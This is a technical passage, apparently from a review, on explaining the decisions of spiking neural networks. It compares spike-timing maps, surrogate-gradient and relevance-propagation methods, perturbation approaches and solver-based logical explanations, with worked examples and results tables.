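Here Nˡ holds the scores of the neurons in layer l, Wˡ holds the weights to the next layer, and P holds the class probabilities, computed as a softmax of the output neurons' membrane potentials. The "diag" means that each neuron's score multiplies that neuron's own weights.

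In a small network, one route might start at an input neuron with a score of 0.64, which connects with weight 0.5 to a hidden neuron with a score of 0.61, which connects with weight −0.4 to the output for "lunch". If the network gives lunch a probability of 0.7, this route contributes about −0.05. The input's total score for lunch is the sum over all such routes.

The weights let TSA separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, which SAM can't do. At any one time step, the class probability multiplies all the inputs' scores for a class by the same number, so it changes how bright that step's map is but not which input ranks highest.

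### Scoring a spike that never came

One version of TSA scores only spikes. A second version also gives a negative score to each step at which a neuron stays silent:

−(1/B) e^(−γ|t−t′|)

where B is the number of neurons in the layer. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a silent neuron lets the next neuron's potential decay, and they divide by B because the effect of one silence depends on all the other inputs.

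With γ = 0.5 and ten neurons in the layer, a neuron that stays silent for eight steps gets a score of about −0.25. Multiplying this by an excitatory weight of 0.4 gives −0.10, which counts as evidence against the class. An inhibitory weight of −0.4 gives +0.10, which counts as evidence for the class because an input that would have suppressed it did not fire.

The formula is a rough approximation. A membrane potential leaks whether or not a spike arrives, so the absence of a spike doesn't cause the decay. The negative score makes more sense as a comparison with what would have happened if a spike had arrived, but then the missing input would be the full weight, not 1/B of it.

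### How well TSA did

Nguyen and colleagues used two datasets. In the synthetic one, two sensors are each on or off, and each of the four combinations is a class. By design, a sensor's silence therefore helps determine the class. When the second sensor is on, for example, the class depends on whether the first is on or off. The other, Activities of Daily Living (ADL), contains 35 days of recordings from binary sensors in two people's homes, with labels such as "sleeping" and "breakfast".

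They trained networks of three depths on each dataset. The paper describes these as having one, two and three hidden layers, but its list of layer sizes shows zero, one and two. Balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over classes, was 93 to 98 per cent on the synthetic data and 50 to 52 per cent on ADL, where always choosing the most common class scores 9.1 per cent.

The evaluation used 100 synthetic and 180 ADL samples and four criteria:

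- *Correctness*: flip the highest-scoring stretches of input, turning spikes into silence and silence into spikes, and track accuracy. Lower is better.
- *Output-completeness*: shuffle every stretch with a score of exactly zero and check whether the predictions survive. Higher is better.
- *Continuity*: change how long sensors stay on by up to 10 per cent and measure the largest change in the map.
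- *Compactness*: add up the absolute scores. A smaller total counts as a smaller explanation.

| Data and network | Correctness: SAM | Correctness: TSA, spikes only | Correctness: TSA with silence | Completeness: SAM | Completeness: TSA, spikes only | Completeness: TSA with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, shallowest | 0.628 | 0.404 | 0.115 | 0.737 | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Synthetic, middle | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.692 | 1.000 |
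| Synthetic, deepest | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.989 |
| ADL, shallowest | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.624 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| ADL, middle | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.170 | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.957 |
| ADL, deepest | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 | 0.553 | 0.631 | 0.991 |

Scoring the absence of spikes improved both measures in every network, except where completeness was already nearly perfect. Adding the weights alone helped much less. Spikes-only TSA clearly beat SAM on correctness in the shallowest networks, but in the deeper ones it performed about as well as SAM or worse.

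This pattern is plausible. A network without hidden layers comes close to adding up decayed, weighted input spikes, which is what TSA computes. With hidden layers, TSA multiplies many numbers smaller than 1, so the scores shrink, and positive and negative routes can cancel. Nguyen and colleagues found that scores for the same input flipped sign from step to step in the deeper networks, and they call for more study before anyone applies TSA to deep networks. The shrinkage also makes TSA look better on compactness than it should. Its total for the synthetic data fell from 0.344 in the shallowest network to below 0.001 in the deepest, probably more because the scores shrank than because the explanation became simpler.

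The signed scores did help explain individual mistakes. In one case, the network labelled a breakfast as lunch. TSA's maps showed that the cupboard sensor supported lunch more strongly than breakfast, and that the network had a slight standing bias against breakfast. SAM couldn't have shown that bias because it has no negative values.

### How much of the gain comes from the tests

The correctness test adds spikes where the input was silent. A map that scores silence can rank silent stretches near the top, so the test soon switches on sensors that were off. In the synthetic task this changes the true class, so an accurate network's answer will no longer match the old label. SAM and spikes-only TSA give silence no score of its own, so with their rankings the test mostly removes spikes first.

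*Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026) measured this kind of advantage on a small spiking transformer that classifies CIFAR10 images. It compared ten attribution methods, none based on spike timing, including Shapley sampling, which removes random combinations of image patches and averages the effect of each patch. When both Shapley sampling and the test blacked patches out, Shapley sampling had the best deletion score of the ten, 0.121 (lower is better). When the test blurred patches instead, the same maps scored 0.390 and ranked about sixth, while a version of Shapley sampling that also used blurring scored 0.204. A good removal score may therefore show only that the method and the test remove parts of the image in the same way.

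Output-completeness shuffles only inputs with a score of exactly zero, so a map that gave every input a tiny score would get a perfect 1.000 without identifying which inputs matter. TSA with silence probably leaves few zeros to shuffle. Compactness doesn't catch this because it adds up the sizes of the scores instead of counting the nonzero ones.

These problems make the size of the gain uncertain. We can be much more confident that silence mattered to the networks, since an accurate network can't solve the synthetic task without using it. For ADL, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an active toaster sensor and inactive bathroom sensors together being evidence for breakfast.

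People may still find such maps hard to use. *Temporal Spike Attribution* (Nguyen, 2021), the thesis that introduced the method, included a user study and found the spikes-only explanations largely comprehensible. The version that also scored silence was more faithful, but it seemed to give too much weight to silent input, which made the explanations incoherent. Most sensors in a home are off at any moment, so this version's maps contain many scores for silence.

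### Maps from spike counts

A third kind of map discards spike times and is used to explain why an image looks unlike the training data. Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks*, built it to accompany a detector for such images.

The detector runs 1,000 training images per class through the network and counts how often each neuron in the last hidden layer fires over 50 time steps. It groups similar count patterns within each class and takes the median of each group as an archetype. For a new image, it adds up the differences between the image's counts and those of the nearest archetype for the predicted class. If the total exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image.

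To make the map, the method multiplies both sets of counts by the network's weights in reverse, layer by layer, back to the input. It sets negative results to zero and takes the difference between the two results at each pixel. Suppose a pixel connects to two hidden neurons with weights 0.5 and −0.2. If those neurons fired 10 and 2 times for the image, the pixel's reconstructed value is 4.6. If the archetype's counts are 4 and 2, its value is 1.6, and the pixel's score is 3.0.

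This calculation does not use the pixel's own spikes, so a dark pixel can score highly. When the network misread a corrupted 4 as a 9, the map highlighted places where a typical 9 would have had ink. The method can therefore point to missing input without a special rule for inputs that do not spike.

Martinez Seras and colleagues tested the maps on networks trained on MNIST digits. They added a small square or a zigzag line to test images, and the maps generally highlighted at least part of the addition. The map for an unaltered 5 with an unusually long tip also highlighted the tip. But this evidence is a few examples judged by eye. The maps also became noisier when the network had two fully connected layers instead of one.

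Detection is easier to measure. The detector ranked an altered digit as stranger than a normal one 94 per cent of the time for squares in a fully connected network, and 76 per cent of the time in a convolutional one. For zigzags, the figures were 81 and 76 per cent. Accurate detection doesn't make the map faithful, because the detector compares spike counts in the hidden layer, whereas the map compares reconstructions at the input, and different counts can have similar reconstructions. The method also assumes a rate code, so two images with the same hidden counts but different spike times get the same map.

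### When recent spikes are not the ones that matter

SAM and TSA both give the most weight to recent, closely spaced spikes. This is roughly right for a leaky neuron with positive input weights, but exceptions are common enough that an analyst should check for them before trusting either map.

*Multi-Depth Temporal Fusion for Feedforward, Locally Trained Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses a first-spike code, in which a feature's value is the time of its first spike. Earlier spikes are stronger evidence, and a missing spike means that the feature is silent. Suppose one feature fires at step 2, another fires at step 8, and the analyst makes a map at step 10 with γ = 0.5. The decay gives the later, weaker feature 0.37 and the earlier, stronger one 0.02. SAM does worse because a neuron that fires only once never has an earlier spike to score, so the whole map is blank. Kim and Panda left single-spike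 networks to future work.

These maps can rank inputs in the wrong order even for a single neuron. In Mostafa's single-spike network, described earlier, inputs of weight 1.5 at time 0 and weight 1 at time 0.5 made a neuron fire at 0.74. Rearranging the formula for the spike time shows that an input contributes w(1 − e^(−a)) towards the threshold of 1, where a is the time since it arrived. The early spike therefore contributed 0.79 and the late one 0.21. Scoring the spikes by exponential decay with the same time constant gives 0.48 for the early spike and 0.79 for the late one. Multiplying these scores by the weights, as TSA does, gives 0.71 and 0.79, which still ranks the late spike higher.

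In Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic task, one of the four classes means that both sensors are off, so it is encoded by their silence. For that class, SAM can highlight only a constantly spiking input that the team added as a bias.

**Slow or absent leaks.** If the membrane potential barely decays, an old spike counts almost as much as a new one. This was true of Kim and Panda's networks, whose output layer had no leak. Early steps can even matter more than later ones, as in the image networks that Kim, Li and colleagues studied, where noise did more harm when it came early.

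**Codes shared between neurons.** SAM relies on closely spaced spikes from the *same* neuron, which may be very rare. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) analysed an 18-layer spiking network that processes each CIFAR100 photograph over four time steps. Its neurons fired an average of 0.072 times per image, so on average at most 3.6 per cent of them can have fired more than once. The study grouped each neuron with the neurons in the previous layer whose spikes correlated with its own. Reliable information about the class appeared only when many neurons in a group fired together, which was rare.

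SAM adds up channels at each location, so it can register some of this joint firing, but only from neurons that have fired before. It can't show that neurons at different locations belong to one group. The finding is correlational, and the study lists causal tests as a next step. But the finding agrees with the jitter experiments of Yu, Sun and Goodman, in which speech networks depended mainly on timing between neurons.

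### A direct test of a timing map

The newer studies mostly do not test SAM or TSA. De Laet and colleagues left both out of their numerical comparison of heatmaps, and Sotero and colleagues included no timing-based method. Dikmen classes SAM as an observational explanation. Dikmen instead used activation patching, with activity from an unaltered run, to find out how a changed spike time affects a speech classifier.

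To apply the same principle to the maps, an analyst could delete the 100 spikes in a hidden layer that SAM or TSA scores highest, run the rest of the network, and record how much the predicted class's score falls. Deleting 100 random spikes, and 100 from the locations with the highest spike counts, would provide two baselines. A second run could move the chosen spikes in time instead of deleting them, which keeps the counts fixed and reduces the risk that the result depends on how the spikes were altered. If the timing map does no better than spike counts in either run, the simpler count map is the better choice for that network.

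## Can gradients explain a network whose spikes have no usable derivative?

A gradient map scores each input by how much the output for a chosen class would change if that input changed slightly. Unlike SAM, it depends on the class and on every weight between the input and the output. In a conventional network, one backward pass produces all the scores. In a spiking network, the exact calculation gives zero for nearly every input, because a slight change almost never pushes a neuron across its threshold.

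Researchers compute gradients for these networks by reusing the surrogate gradient from training, a smooth function that replaces the spike's derivative. The analyst has to choose the function's shape. A bad choice shows up as poor accuracy during training, but there is no similar sign in an explanation, because every surrogate produces an attribution map.

### How the surrogate's shape changes a map

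Suppose two inputs each feed a separate hidden neuron, and both hidden neurons connect to the output with weight 1. The first input has weight 0.3, and its neuron's membrane potential U is 0.92, just below the threshold θ of 1. The second input has weight 0.6, and its neuron's potential is 0.4. With a sigmoid of steepness k, the stand-in slope is kσ(1 − σ), where σ is the sigmoid's value at k(U − θ).

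With k = 1, the slopes at the two neurons are 0.25 and 0.23. The inputs score 0.07 and 0.14, so the second ranks higher. With k = 25, the slopes are 2.6 and 0.000008. The first input scores 0.79 and the second almost zero, so the ranking reverses, even though the network's spikes are identical for both values of k.

The surrogate's width matters more here than its height. In a plain feedforward network, every route from input to output crosses one spike function per layer, so doubling the height rescales the whole attribution map without changing the ranking of inputs. The width determines which neurons pass any gradient back. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the width must also suit the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a rectangular surrogate of width 1 covers voltages from −0.3 to 0.7, so gradient flows through neurons that are far from firing.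 With a threshold of 5, it covers only 4.5 to 5.5, and most neurons pass nothing back.

Researchers usually pick these settings to help training rather than to explain an input, as in the following two papers. *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* (2026) uses a steepness of 2 for audio and 8 for an image task because these values gave the best accuracy in preliminary runs. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses a peak of 0.3, tuned to a threshold of 0.5.

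A less visible setting is whether the gradient passes through the reset, which it does not in *Decoupling the clocks*. Suppose a neuron would have fired at step 3, but an input makes it fire at step 2 and the reset then prevents the later spike. The input has moved a spike without adding one, yet a gradient that skips the reset still gives the input positive credit at both steps.

### SNN-Grad and SNN-IG

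Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, adapted two standard gradient methods. The simpler one, SNN-Grad3D, works on event-camera recordings:

1. Run the network and count each output neuron's spikes. The neuron with the most spikes gives the predicted class, and its count is the class score.
2. Differentiate that count with the surrogate, back through every layer and time step.
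3. Record one score for every pixel at every time step. It estimates how much the count would change if a spike appeared or disappeared there.

The last step stretches the method, because a gradient describes tiny changes and a spike can only appear or disappear whole. Integrated gradients, the second method, is meant to deal with large changes. It averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline x′ to the real input x:

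IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

In a smooth network, the scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the input x and the baseline x′. This property is called completeness.

For images, SNN-IG2D builds the path by starting from a black image and brightening it in stages until it becomes the original. It converts each stage into spikes, computes the SNN-Grad scores, and integrates them. Event data have no intermediate values between a spike and no spike, so SNN-IG3D builds its path over time, starting from an empty recording and sampling more and more time steps from the original until the recording is complete. Every stage is a valid binary input, but the input changes in jumps, so the completeness theorem no longer applies, regardless of the surrogate.

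To explain a picture, SNN-Grad2D and SNN-IG2D must turn scores for spikes into scores for pixels. Both add each pixel's scores over time, the rule that worked best of those Bitar and colleagues tried. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so a pixel with +0.5 at one step and −0.5 at another gets zero, the same as a pixel with no influence.

The spike encoding also changes the maps. Bitar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four encodings and got very different maps for the same pictures. A first-spike code gave the cleanest maps. In their version, each pixel fires once within 256 time steps, black first and white last, the reverse of the latency code described earlier. Poisson coding, a random rate code, and burst coding gave noisy maps that did not seem to focus on the object. Bitar and colleagues also note that a clean map isn't necessarily correct.

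### What happened when the marked inputs were removed

Bitar and colleagues tested the maps by deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-scoring inputs first and tracks how fast the network fails. Insertion starts with none of the inputs and adds the highest-scoring first. They used small convolutional networks that reached 63 per cent accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 and 81.4 per cent on DVS Gesture. The CIFAR-10 tests used 600 correctly classified images.

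On the encoded pictures, SNN-IG2D restored accuracy to about 50 per cent with 5 per cent of the spikes. SAM did worse than random at every layer tested, but better than random when its scores were multiplied by −1, so the most active regions were apparently less important than the rest. On the gestures, however, ordinary SAM beat the inverted version. High activity therefore doesn't reliably indicate either high or low importance.

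The most striking result is for SNN-IG3D on gestures, where deleting or inserting under 5 per cent of the possible spike locations was enough to destroy or restore the network's prediction completely. But an event recording is mostly empty, so 5 per cent of its locations may hold a large share of its actual spikes. A random ranking mostly deletes empty locations, so a fairer baseline would delete random spikes that occurred.

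The spike tests on pictures also have a problem. In the first-spike code, every pixel fires exactly once, and a black pixel fires early. Deleting a spike produces a pixel that never fires, which the network did not see in training. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the missing information.

### Sending relevance back through the voltage

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no derivative of the spike. It starts with a relevance score at the output and divides it among the neurons that produced the output, layer by layer, down to the input. *EventRPG* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to spiking networks with a rule called SLTRP, which also divides relevance between time steps.

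Between layers, each neuron's relevance at a time step goes to the neurons feeding it at that step, in proportion to weight times spike. Inside a spiking neuron, the voltage has two sources: the voltage left over from the previous step, and the new input. If both are positive, the share of relevance that moves back one step is

p[t] = cV[t−1] / (cV[t−1] + dI[t])

where c is the leak factor and d scales the input I. The rest, 1 − p[t], stays at step t and goes to the layer below. The full rule computes separate shares for positive and negative amounts and mixes them with two weights that sum to 1.

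The pair detector described earlier shows how this works. With c = 0.9, d = 1 and input spikes of weight 0.6 at steps 1 and 4, the neuron fires at step 4 with a voltage of 1.04, of which 0.44 is left over from the first spike. If the output spike has a relevance of 1, the input spike at step 4 keeps 0.58, and the other 0.42 moves back through steps 3 and 2, which had no input, to the spike at step 1. Each input spike's relevance equals its share of the voltage.

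Total relevance is conserved, because each step only splits the relevance it receives and the voltage before the first step is zero. Sun and colleagues prove this for every neuron in a spiking layer, and a similar proof covers the connections between layers once the bias terms are dropped. The proofs divide by the total positive and total negative contributions, so both must be nonzero unless the weight on the negative part is zero. Conservation is little evidence of faithfulness, because a rule that split relevance equally among all inputs would also conserve it.

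These equations omit the reset, which can greatly change how credit is assigned. If the same neuron receives input spikes at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a soft reset it fires at step 2 with a voltage of 1.14, and again at step 4. The first two inputs get 31 per cent of the credit for the second output spike if V[2] is the voltage before the reset, but only 2 per cent if the calculation first subtracts the reset. The lower figure fits the neuron better, since the reset removed nearly all of the voltage from those inputs. An analyst who uses the rule should check which voltage the software stores.

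The relevance calculation also leaves out the threshold. Relevance passes unchanged from a spike to the voltage that produced it. A silent neuron contributes its weight times zero, so it receives no relevance even if it narrowly missed its threshold, whereas a surrogate gradient might give it one of the highest scores in the layer. Silent inputs get no score either, which is a weakness on tasks such as the home-sensor one, where silence is evidence.

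Sun and colleagues evaluated the maps by using them as masks on the input. Average Increase measures how often the class score rises when the network receives only the highlighted parts, and Average Drop measures how far the score falls. High increases and low drops are better. Each cell below gives the increase, then the drop.

| Dataset | SAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SLTRP, input map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
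| N-Caltech101 | 0.86 / 22.33 | 12.03 / 41.71 | 24.82 / 10.32 | 34.17 / 4.19 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 1.23 / 46.83 | 8.31 / 22.15 | 6.23 / 26.33 | 9.51 / 19.98 |
| N-Cars | 5.24 / 5.89 | 21.77 / 17.74 | 26.04 / 5.41 | 22.84 / 6.75 |
| DVS Gesture | 8.27 / 10.83 | 0.41 / 67.09 | 7.99 / 10.41 | 21.17 / 13.95 |
| SL-Animals | 20.60 / 8.23 | 0.80 / 81.44 | 11.78 / 22.21 | 22.30 / 20.79 |

The first two datasets are pictures converted to events, N-Cars contains street recordings with and without a car, and SL-Animals contains signs for animals in Spanish Sign Language. SLTRP did best on the converted pictures. On the two movement datasets, SLTRP had the highest increase of these four maps, but SAM had a smaller drop on both. A mask that keeps the whole input scores zero on both measures, so a small drop may only mean that the map is broad. Grad-CAM nearly failed on the movement datasets. It relies on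 surrogate gradients, but so does Grad-CAM++, which did much better, so the surrogate can't be the only cause.

A faster version of the rule, SLRP, averages over time before it divides anything. On DVS Gesture it scored 22.20 and 13.86, about the same as SLTRP. On a spiking VGG11 it took 0.07 seconds per map, compared with 0.19 for SLTRP. These tests give no evidence that scores for separate time steps are worth the extra computing time, but an analyst who wants to know *when* an input mattered has to compute them.

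### Removing inputs instead of differentiating

Perturbation methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they don't need spikes to have a derivative. LIME switches off random parts of the input, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. RISE applies many random masks to the input and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high. SHAP estimates Shapley values, like the Shapley sampling described earlier.

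On the pixel tests, LIME and RISE identified important pixels well, and SNN-IG2D did not beat them. However, LIME and RISE were much slower than the gradient methods. On CIFAR-10, Bitar and colleagues measured 0.026 seconds per map for SNN-Grad2D, 1.54 for SNN-IG2D with 50 stages, 13.27 for RISE and 49.78 for LIME. These times depend heavily on the code and the network. For example, SAM took 8.39 seconds in this comparison but about 0.03 in Sun and colleagues' comparison.

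The number of runs is a more stable measure of computation. Sotero and colleagues estimated Shapley values by dividing each picture into 64 patches and adding them in 16 random orders, which takes 1,040 runs of the network per picture. Treating each of the 350,000 possible spikes in a spoken digit this way would take about 5.6 million runs. In practice, the analyst has to group spikes into blocks of channels and time, so the explanation can't be finer than those blocks.

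These methods also need a way to represent a missing input, and the choice affects the attributions. When Sotero and colleagues replaced patches with black and then with blurred versions, the two sets of Shapley maps had an average rank correlation of only 0.31. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) also show in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* that SHAP, unlike their logical method, does not guarantee that it will avoid marking completely irrelevant features.

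Sotero and colleagues propose thermal integration, which leaves the input unchanged. It makes the neurons and attention links belonging to each patch fire at random, at their usual average rate. It then restores them patch by patch, in several stages of decreasing randomness, and credits each change in the output to the patch just restored. The scores add up exactly to the total change in the output. On six removal tests, thermal integration always ranked fourth or better out of ten, while Shapley sampling ranked sixth or seventh on some tests, regardless of what it substituted for missing patches.

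The full version needs 13,328 runs per picture. A single-stage version needs only 1,040 but does slightly worse. The maps are also noisy. Those computed from two halves of the random samples correlated at 0.63. The test networks were small and reached 64.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a large one.

### Explaining a stand-in network

Another option is to train a conventional network to imitate the spiking one, then explain the imitation. Jung (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, did this with a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without spikes or time steps, and explained it with SHAP. In a case study on detecting malicious network traffic, the perceptron reached up to 87 per cent accuracy. In another, on personalised modelling of depression, anxiety and diet were the main factors in the explanations,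 though Jung notes that the clinical data were scarce and unbalanced.

After the extra training, an analyst can apply any tool made for conventional networks to the stand-in, but the resulting explanation may be true of the stand-in and false of the SNN. Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two networks that are each right 87 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 26 per cent of inputs if their errors don't overlap. The relevant measure is how often the stand-in gives the same answer as the SNN, including when the SNN is wrong.

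A stand-in network may match the SNN's outputs on all the available data and still use different features. If two symptoms always occur together, for example, one network may use the first and the other the second. The analyst can look for this by running both networks on artificial inputs where one symptom appears without the other. A stand-in without time steps also can't show which spike times the SNN used.

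LIME takes the same risk on a smaller scale, because its linear model is a stand-in for the network near one input.

### Is a surrogate gradient the gradient of anything?

Gygax and Zenke found that a surrogate gradient can point in the opposite direction from the true one (*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, 2024). They used a small network of neurons whose response is steep but smooth, so that a true gradient existed for comparison.

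In Gygax and Zenke's example, a neuron influences the output along two routes, one through a weight of 0.05 that raises the output and one through a weight of 0.1 that lowers it. The true slopes on these routes are 0.070 and 0.0067, leaving out a positive factor that both routes share. Multiplying each slope by its weight gives contributions of 0.0035 and −0.0007, so the total is positive. A surrogate a quarter as steep gives slopes of 0.23 and 0.17, which change the contributions to 0.011 and −0.017 and make the total negative. Gygax and Zenke differentiated with respect to a weight, but a gradient with respect to the input adds up the same routes, so an attribution map can show evidence for a class as evidence against it.

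They also moved the weights around a closed loop and added up the output changes that the surrogate predicted. A real gradient would give a total of zero, because the loop ends where it began, but the surrogate's total was not zero, so the surrogate is not the gradient of any function. This undermines integrated gradients in particular, because the sum of the scores then depends on the integration path.

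Sotero and colleagues found that, in trained networks, integrated-gradient scores for pixels missed the actual change in output by a median of 24 per cent. The clearest evidence comes from applying the method to attention maps, the tables showing which patches influence which. The scores matched the change in output to within about one part in 10,000 when the network's other neurons were all smooth, but missed it by 6.5 per cent with LIF neurons.

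Gygax and Zenke's own analysis provides a partial defence. If a neuron fires at random, with a probability given by a sigmoid of its voltage, the slope of that sigmoid is the exact derivative of the neuron's average output. A surrogate map could therefore explain a noisy version of the network, though this is exact for a single neuron and only approximate in a deeper network. The noisy version may also behave quite differently from the real one. With a sigmoid steepness of 1, a noisy neuron at a voltage of 0.92 would fire 48 per cent of the time, but the real neuron would never fire.

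### How much does the choice of surrogate matter in practice?

Several recent studies bear indirectly on this question. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives, for a network with two hidden layers, that the surrogate's slope changes only the gradient's size near the output, but changes both its size and direction further back. Input gradients pass back through every layer, so the slope should distort them most.

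Research on robustness to deliberately altered inputs uses the same input gradients. According to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), a very sharp surrogate makes most of these gradients vanish, while a very flat one makes them a poor guide to how the output changes. Even the surrogate used in training is unreliable here, because it was meant for improving weights, and a network released only for inference may not include it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that testing with the training surrogate alone can make a network look more robust than it is, so it tries several surrogates. Dikmen found that searches guided by surrogate gradients missed rare changes of decision when the number of trials was limited. Liu and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with SAM because they expected surrogate error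 to bias the maps.

None of these studies compares attribution maps from different surrogates on the same trained network. The experiment would be easy because changing the surrogate doesn't change any spikes in the forward pass. Computing ten SNN-Grad maps of one image, each with a different surrogate steepness, would take about a quarter of a second at the speed Bitar and colleagues measured. Inputs that rank highly in all ten maps are safer to report than inputs that rank highly in only one or two.

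The main reply to the objection is the practical one that a map should be judged by what happens when the marked inputs are removed, however the map was computed. This is a good standard because removal tests run the real network with its real spikes. SNN-Grad and SNN-IG beat random rankings on most tests, so by that standard their maps reflect something true about the networks. But a removal test checks only a ranking of inputs, and it has the bias that Sotero and colleagues found.

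The deletion test may also fail to detect wrong signs. Bitar and colleagues got better results from SNN-IG in every experiment when they ranked inputs by the absolute value of their scores. If the signs had been right, deleting the inputs marked as evidence *against* the class should have helped the network. The result suggests that many signs were wrong, or that removing any influential input does harm. Deleting the positive and negative inputs in separate runs would help distinguish these explanations.

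Applied work does not always include a removal test. Nasif, Jahin and Mridha (2025), in *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization*, built an SNN that detects 90.8 per cent of fraudulent bank-account applications at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. They explain its decisions with the absolute surrogate gradient of the loss, and treat agreement between these scores and the network's spike activity as validation. This agreement is weak support, because a map of spike activity did worse than random on Bitar and colleagues' pictures. An applicant also can't learn from absolute values whether a feature counted for or against them.

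## Can an explanation of a spiking network be proved correct?

A removal test checks an attribution map only on the altered inputs that the experimenter picks. A logical explanation is a stronger claim that the output cannot change as long as certain inputs keep their values, whatever values the other inputs take. Kar and colleagues proved such claims for small spiking networks that classify handwritten digits. They translated each network into Boolean equations and gave these to an automatic solver.

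### Turning spikes into equations

Every weight in these networks is 0 or 1, or in a second version, −1, 0 or 1. The neurons don't leak, and a spike resets the voltage to zero. The translation gives each neuron one variable per time step, which is true if the neuron fires at that step. The image determines the input neurons' variables, and an equation determines each of the others. The equations form a causal model because they show which variables directly control which others.

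Take a neuron with three inputs, a, b and c, each of weight 1, and a threshold of 2. If no voltage remains from the previous step, its equation is

spike ↔ (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "exactly when". The neuron fires when at least two of its inputs do. If an earlier spike has left a voltage of 1, a single input is enough, and the equation becomes spike ↔ a ∨ b ∨ c.

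Kar and colleagues prove that a pattern of spikes satisfies all the equations if and only if it follows the network's firing rule. This is a big advantage over explaining a stand-in network.

### Dropping one input at a time

An abductive explanation is a set of values from the actual input that guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any one value breaks the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed such explanations for conventional neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), and Kar and colleagues use the same simple search.

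The search starts with the whole input as the explanation, then frees one input value at a time. After each step, the solver checks whether the freed inputs could take any values that change the output. The last input freed goes back into the explanation if the solver finds such values, and stays out if the solver proves there are none.

Suppose a, b and c all fire, so the toy neuron fires too.

1. Free a. The spikes from b and c already reach the threshold, so a stays out.
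2. Free b as well. If a and b are both silent, c alone brings the voltage only to 1 and the neuron doesn't fire. So b goes back.
3. Free c, with a still free. If both are silent, b alone isn't enough, so c goes back.

The explanation is "b and c fired". If the search had started with c, it would have returned "a and b fired", which is equally correct. A reader who sees only one of these explanations might wrongly conclude that the input it leaves out was unimportant.

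Explanations can also differ in length, and this search may not find the shortest. It needs one solver call per input, whereas Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding a shortest explanation can take exponentially many.

Unlike TSA, the search needs no special rule for silent inputs. If only a fires, the toy neuron stays silent. The explanation is "b and c were silent", because a cannot reach the threshold alone.

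### Accuracy, search time and length

Kar and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on MNIST images of 784 pixels. Networks with weights of 0 and 1 learned to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 9, and those with weights of −1, 0 and 1 learned all ten digits. Each network had two versions. One received the image as a random rate code over several steps, and the other received it in a single step, with each pixel either on or off.

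| Digits | Hidden neurons | Accuracy, rate code (%) | Time steps, rate code | Accuracy, single step (%) | Mean SMT search time (minutes) | Mean explanation length (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 8 | 95.27 | 8 | 93.41 | 3 | 98 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 16 | 94.62 | 16 | 91.66 | 8 | 214 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 32 | 94.29 | 16 | 93.63 | 8 | 164 |
| all ten | 32 | 91.06 | 4 | 85.03 | 60 | 280 |
| all ten | 64 | 92.03 | 4 | 86.10 | 47 | 432 |
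| all ten | 128 | 92.16 | 4 | 87.00 | 16 | 437 |

The search times in the table come from an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic. With a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false formulas, the three-digit searches took between 5.8 and 11.1 hours. The times differ because of how each solver represents a threshold. The SMT version expresses "at least 10 of these 20 inputs fired" as one inequality, while the SAT version lists all 616,666 sets of 10 or more inputs.

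Among the ten-digit networks, the largest was the fastest to explain, possibly because its explanations are long. Keeping a pixel in an explanation requires only one counterexample, while dropping a pixel requires a proof covering every case, which usually takes longer.

Kar and colleagues also ran SHAP on one of their networks and counted a pixel as relevant if the size of its score exceeded a threshold. With 10,000 samples, 57 per cent of the pixels counted as relevant had zero weight to every hidden neuron, so they could not have affected the output. With a million samples, the share was 37 per cent. An abductive explanation can never include such a pixel, because the solver would prove it unnecessary.

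SHAP's errors in this comparison come from sampling rather than from the theory behind it, since an exact Shapley value is zero for an input that never affects the output. The number of errors also depends on the chosen threshold, and an analyst could remove the disconnected pixels by checking the weights. The more valuable guarantee of an abductive explanation is that each of its pixels is necessary, given the others.

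### Why time is expensive

Kar and colleagues left out the leak because it makes the translation harder. For example, if a neuron has a single input of weight 1 and never resets, its voltage after ten steps without a leak is a whole number from 0 to 10. With a leak factor of 0.9, each of the 1,024 possible spike patterns gives a different voltage. The weights have to be whole numbers for a similar reason.

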